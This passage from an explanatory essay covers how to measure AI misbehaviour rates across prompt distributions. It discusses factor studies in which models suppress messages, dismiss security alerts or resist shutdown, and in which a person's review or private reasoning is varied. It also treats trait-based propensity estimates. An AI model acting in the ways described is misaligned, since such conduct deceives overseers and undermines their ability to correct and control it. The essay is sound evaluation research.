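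Separate rates also show what went into an average. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios and reported the share that each model handled well. The scenarios include 239 on manipulation but only 75 on robustness to attacks, so manipulation has about three times as much weight in the overall figure. They found robustness to be a weakness across all the model families, so giving the categories equal weight would probably lower the overall figures.

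Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, built a tool for this kind of reweighting. A reader can select the kinds of prompt that matter to them, change the weights and see how the ranking of models changes. The tool uses data from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' responses and vote for the better one. The data cover 135,634 votes on 53 models over about three months in 2025. About 30% of the prompts concern programming and software development, and more than 1,000 contain only a greeting. Voters picked a winner for 79% of the greetings, although the responses were often nearly identical.

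The votes measure preferences rather than misbehaviour, but the arithmetic is the same, and the order of the models varies between kinds of prompt. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) ranked ten models on similar data. One model rose from third in the baseline ranking to first on prompts labelled "specificity", and its confidence interval narrowed from several places to first place alone. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that models whose overall accuracy differs by less than 5 percentage points can have quite different strengths.

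Readers can reweight only the kinds of prompt that an evaluator has defined. Within each kind, r_k is still an average over the evaluator's own prompts. Model A's 50% on contrived prompts might combine 90% on role-play prompts with 10% on an equal number of others. A reader whose contrived prompts are nearly all role-play would then need the 90% figure, but a table with a single row for contrived prompts would show only the 50%.

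More detailed categories reduce this problem but leave fewer prompts in each. If an evaluator divides 10,000 prompts equally among 400 categories, each gets 25. Finding no failures in 25 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%.

Jung and colleagues faced the same trade-off between descriptive detail and statistical power, and chose to group the prompts into 400 clusters. A language model then proposed broader categories, and the researchers moved 13% of the clusters and added some categories by hand. To check how much these choices mattered, they repeated the process with between 100 and 600 clusters. They compared which prompts fell into categories with especially high or low divergence, and the classifications matched for 86% of prompts. The categories therefore seem fairly stable under this method, although a different team could have divided the prompts by the user's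 profession, for example, instead of by topic.

Finally, readers may not know their own shares. A company can count programming questions in its logs, but it can't easily predict how many attackers it will attract.

### Ranges over a stated set of distributions

An evaluator can instead specify a set of plausible distributions and report the lowest and highest rates they produce. If contrived prompts make up between 0.05% and 0.5% of the mix, and each model's rate on each kind of prompt stays the same, model A's overall rate is between 0.035% and 0.26% and model B's is between 0.10% and 0.15%. These limits are easy to calculate because they occur at the smallest and largest shares of contrived prompts.

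Two models' ranges can overlap even when it is clear which model has the lower rate. Suppose model C misbehaves on 0.005% of everyday prompts and 40% of contrived ones. Its range is 0.025% to 0.20%, which overlaps heavily with A's. But C has a lower rate than A on both kinds of prompt, so it has a lower rate under every mix of them. An evaluator comparing models should therefore calculate the range of the difference between their rates, using the same D for both models each time.

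The counts published by Järviniemi and colleagues show how much an average rate can depend on which reasonable weights are chosen. Their 11 environments come from six basic scenarios, some of which have two or three versions. One could weight all environments equally or all scenarios equally. Their statistical analysis used a compromise, dividing each environment's weight by the square root of the number of versions of its scenario. The three sets of weights give the following average rates.

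| Weights | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for each environment | 23.6% | 19.8% |
| Square-root compromise | 21.1% | 21.2% |
| Equal for each scenario | 18.4% | 22.9% |

Opus 4.1 has the higher rate under the first set of weights, Haiku 4.5 has the higher rate under the last, and the two are almost equal under the compromise. Giving only one row would suggest an order that the data don't support. Giving all three shows that the order depends on how one treats several versions of the same scenario.

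The result still depends on which distributions the evaluator includes. If the set allows every mix of everyday and contrived prompts, model A's range is 0.01% to 50%, which is too wide to be useful. A narrow set gives a more informative range but may leave out the distribution that a reader cares about. An evaluator who wants a flattering result could also choose the set after seeing the rates, so publishing the set beforehand would help.

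Such a range contains the true rate if the true distribution is in the set and the rates for each kind are correct, but it isn't a confidence interval and gives no probability that it does. The evaluator also has to allow for sampling error in each r_k, which widens the range.

### Measuring the effect of a change

Järviniemi and colleagues designed their study to measure how changes to a situation affect a model's behaviour, not how often the behaviour occurs. They collected 628,653 samples in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message or dismissing a security alert. In each sample they set 12 factors of the situation independently at random. They call six of these factors strategic, because arguments about AI risk suggest that they should affect a model that pursues its own goals.

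| Strategic factors | Other factors |
|---|---|
| The model's instructions give it a goal | Instructions to avoid actions that people wouldn't want |
| The model's goal conflicts with that of the humans | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| The model faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| A person will review the model's actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
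| Misbehaving would achieve its purpose | Date of the scenario |
| The model's reasoning is private | Name of the tag around the model's reasoning |

Seven of the 11 environments left out at least one of the 12 factors, because Järviniemi and colleagues found it hard to design situations that could meaningfully include them all and still meet their other requirements.

One reason to study changes is that a rate can have several explanations. Suppose a model resists being shut down in a scenario that researchers built to provoke resistance. The model may generally tend to preserve itself, or the scenario may provoke bad behaviour of any kind. Comparing versions of the scenario with and without a threat to the model helps separate these explanations. Researchers have to avoid the circular analysis described earlier, in which they tune the version with the threat but not the control.

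A low rate is also ambiguous. If a newly trained model rarely interferes with a shutdown, it may care less about its own survival, or it may just be more reluctant to interfere with processes people have set up. The two explanations predict different behaviour when the threat to the model doesn't resemble a shutdown. To test for self-preservation more directly, researchers can measure whether the model interferes more when interference would change the outcome.

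Järviniemi and colleagues report effects as odds ratios. The odds of a behaviour are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 2 takes a rate from 1% to about 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98%. They prefer this scale because a rise from 1% to 5% is more significant than one from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points. Their regression has the form

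log(odds) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂,

where b is the baseline for a particular model and environment, and each c is the effect of one factor. If this equation is correct, the estimated effects don't depend on how provocative each environment is overall, or on how often the researchers chose each setting.

### What the factor study found

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict over goals, telling the model to avoid unwanted actions, and telling it to act independently or consult people. Overall, the strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. Their relative importance showed no clear trend with model capability, but more capable models seemed more sensitive to conflicts over goals.

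Whether misbehaviour would achieve its purpose had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as some evidence that the models respond more to the prominent parts of a story than to the consequences of their actions. They add that this factor was often subtler than the others, so some models may not have detected it.

When goal instructions or goal conflicts had a clear effect in a given model and environment, they increased misbehaviour in 92% of cases. The direction of the effect was less consistent for threats to the model. The direction of an effect depends less on D than a rate does, since a change that raises p(x) on every prompt raises the rate under every D.

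The size of an effect is less certain, because it depends on which environments the researchers include. In four of the 11 environments, the supposed misbehaviour might have been innocent. In the one about buying computer chips, for example, models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. Without these four, the effects of goals and goal conflicts became much smaller for the more capable half of the models, while the effects of most other factors hardly changed. The apparent trend towards greater sensitivity to goal conflicts therefore depends largely on a few debatable environments.

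Part of the difficulty is that the equation gives each factor the same effect, whatever the other factors are. Järviniemi and colleagues checked for a few interactions, found nothing significant, and didn't look further. For selected models and environments, a regression with extra details explained about half of the variation that such a regression could explain, and the standard 12-factor version often explained much less. If the effect of a goal conflict varies between situations, the reported odds ratio is an average over the situations the researchers built. They gave the model a conflicting goal in 75% of samples and threatened it with replacement in 50%, partly to see more misbehaviour. They acknowledge that "there is no canonical choice of a sampling distribution".

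Even if an odds ratio is the same on every prompt, the odds ratio calculated from average rates can be different. Suppose an instruction multiplies the odds by 9 on two equally common kinds of prompt. It raises the rate from 10% to 50% on one kind and from 90% to 98.8% on the other. The average rises from 50% to 74.4%, an odds ratio of only 2.9. The regression prevents this for differences between environments by giving each environment its own baseline, but prompts also differ within an environment.

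To predict how many failures a change will cause, an evaluator still needs the original rate, which depends on D. Doubling the odds of failure adds about one failure per 100,000 prompts if the original rate was 0.001%, and about 17,000 if it was 33%.

Järviniemi and colleagues accept many of these limits and add that the newest Claude models in the study often suspected they were being tested. They also argue that researchers can use other methods, provided they try to infer what causes the behaviour and don't only count how often it occurs.

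### Propensity as a latent trait

Psychologists often explain a person's answers by a latent trait, which is a property that they can't observe directly but can estimate from behaviour. In an ability test, a common model gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = σ(a · (θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a determines how quickly the probability rises as ability increases. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Someone who takes an easy test and someone who takes a hard one will have different scores, but the model can put their abilities on the same scale.

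Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, apply this idea to propensities. They point out that more of a propensity isn't always better or worse. An investor can lose money by being too reckless or too cautious. They therefore give each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and use a curve that rises and then falls:

P = A · σ(a · (θ − l)) · σ(a · (u − θ)).

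P is now the probability that the model chooses the unbiased answer. The first σ is small if θ is too low for the question, and the second is small if θ is too high. The constant A makes the curve reach 1 halfway between the limits. The curve is also steeper for narrow intervals, which keeps P close to 50% at each limit.

For example, one question offers a researcher guaranteed funding of $500, guaranteed funding of $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The best answer is $500. On a scale from −3 (seeks risk at any cost) to +3 (avoids risk at any cost), the question's interval is −1 to +3, so a model that strongly seeks risk would take the gamble, but caution doesn't lead to a wrong answer.

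A language model, GPT-4.1, set these intervals using a written rubric that describes each level from −3 to +3.

1. It identifies the unbiased answer.
2. Starting from 0, it moves down one level at a time and asks whether someone at that level would still choose the unbiased answer more than half the time. The last level with a "yes" is the lower limit.
3. It does the same upwards to find the upper limit.

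The evaluator then runs the tested model on many questions and finds the value of θ that makes its answers most probable.

Suppose a model has θ = +1 for risk aversion. With the basic steepness set to 1, the formula gives it a 100% chance of answering without bias when a question's interval is −1 to +3, and a 14% chance when the interval is −3 to 0. On a test with nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second, about 9% of its answers would be biased, compared with about 78% if the proportions were reversed. Both tests should give the same estimate of θ, apart from sampling error. An evaluator could also predict the rate on a new set of prompts without running the model again, by setting the prompts' intervals and averaging the formula over them.

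### How well the trait estimates work

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method on 12 models and four propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a readiness to give opinions on subjects one doesn't know, which they call ultracrepidarianism. They wrote instructions meant to move a model to each level from −3 to +3, then compared the instructed levels with the method's estimates. The correlation was at least 0.9 in most cases, but there were exceptions, such as 0.12 for Nemotron on introversion.

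These instructions make the trait unusually consistent, because they tell the model to always follow one preference. Without them, the fit for risk aversion was much poorer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measure fit with a pseudo-R², which is about 0 if the trait predicts answers no better than a constant rate and 1 if it predicts them perfectly. When instructed to avoid risk at any cost, the models scored between 0.81 and 0.86. Without that instruction, 10 of the 12 scored 0.07 or less. This may partly be because a model with little bias gives the unbiased answer to most questions, which leaves little for the trait to explain. For ultracrepidarianism, scores without instructions were higher, from 0.29 to 0.62.

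They also tested whether propensities help predict performance on other tasks. They trained a program to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using 18 ratings of the abilities the question requires, then added the propensity intervals as inputs. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

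On 360 questions, half of which couldn't be answered from the text provided, adding the intervals for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019, from about 0.68. The other test used six existing benchmarks that weren't designed to measure propensities. When the program had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, the intervals made no significant difference (+0.0015). When it predicted results on a benchmark it hadn't trained on, they raised the AUROC by 0.019, with improvements for 10 of the 12 models.

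Prediction on an unseen benchmark is the more relevant test here because it resembles a change of D. But the improvement is small, and the program's inputs describe the questions, not the tested model's estimated θ. The result shows that the intervals contain useful information. It is weaker evidence that a θ estimated on one set of prompts can predict the rate on another. Testing that would require comparing predicted and observed rates directly.

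### Choosing rubrics and questions

Trait estimates depend on the rubric and the intervals rather than on the mix of prompts. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities, including need for power, altruism, Machiavellianism and respect for tradition. A team of experts wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4o used them to write 8,376 questions, each with an intended interval.

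Romero and colleagues then had GPT-5.1 set the intervals again without seeing the intended ones. Both limits matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level for 83.2%. Among the 14 largest sets of questions, the rate of exact matches varied by propensity, from 6.2% for psychopathy to 62.1% for cooperativeness.

A difference of one level can matter a great deal. In the earlier example, a model with θ = +1 had a 14% chance of giving the unbiased answer when the interval ran from −3 to 0. Raising the upper limit to +1 increases the chance to 54%. The rater often made this kind of change, extending intervals that the question writer had ended at 0. If such errors all go in the same direction, adding more questions won't remove them.

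Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the intervals are right, because both models worked from the same rubrics. Romero and colleagues say that there is no ground truth, and that the rubrics will have to be validated by how well they predict the behaviour of AI systems. The battery doesn't yet estimate the propensity of any AI system. Romero and colleagues also accept that no list of propensities can be complete, and they chose theirs mostly from research on people. A behaviour such as lying about a broken tool may not correspond closely to any of the 28 propensities.

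### Whether behaviour varies along one trait

A trait estimate helps predict behaviour on new prompts only if that behaviour depends on the same trait. There is some evidence that models that do well on one good behaviour tend to do well on others. Petrova and Burden found this pattern when they applied factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind correlated scores, to 37 behaviours such as honesty under pressure and acceptance of correction. They compare it to the general factor that psychologists find in intelligence tests.

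Self-preservation was an exception. Models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on the general factor, so that factor would be a poor guide to a behaviour many evaluators care about.

The correlations also describe differences between 24 models from nine companies. A company that puts more effort into safety training may improve many behaviours at once, even if they have separate causes inside each model. A new training method might then improve honesty without improving resistance to manipulation, and the general factor would no longer predict one from the other.

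The reversals in the counts from Järviniemi and colleagues are evidence against a single trait that governs all unsanctioned behaviour and always leads to more misbehaviour as it increases. If there were such a trait, the model with more of it would have the higher rate in every environment, so Claude Opus 4 would be worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both of the environments described earlier, or better in both. The two-sided curve can allow for a reversal, because a model may do badly on some prompts by having too much of a trait and on others by having too little. The environments may instead involve different traits, such as a willingness to harm others in one and a reluctance to follow a doubtful instruction in the other. An evaluator would then have to estimate several traits and work out which matter for each new prompt.
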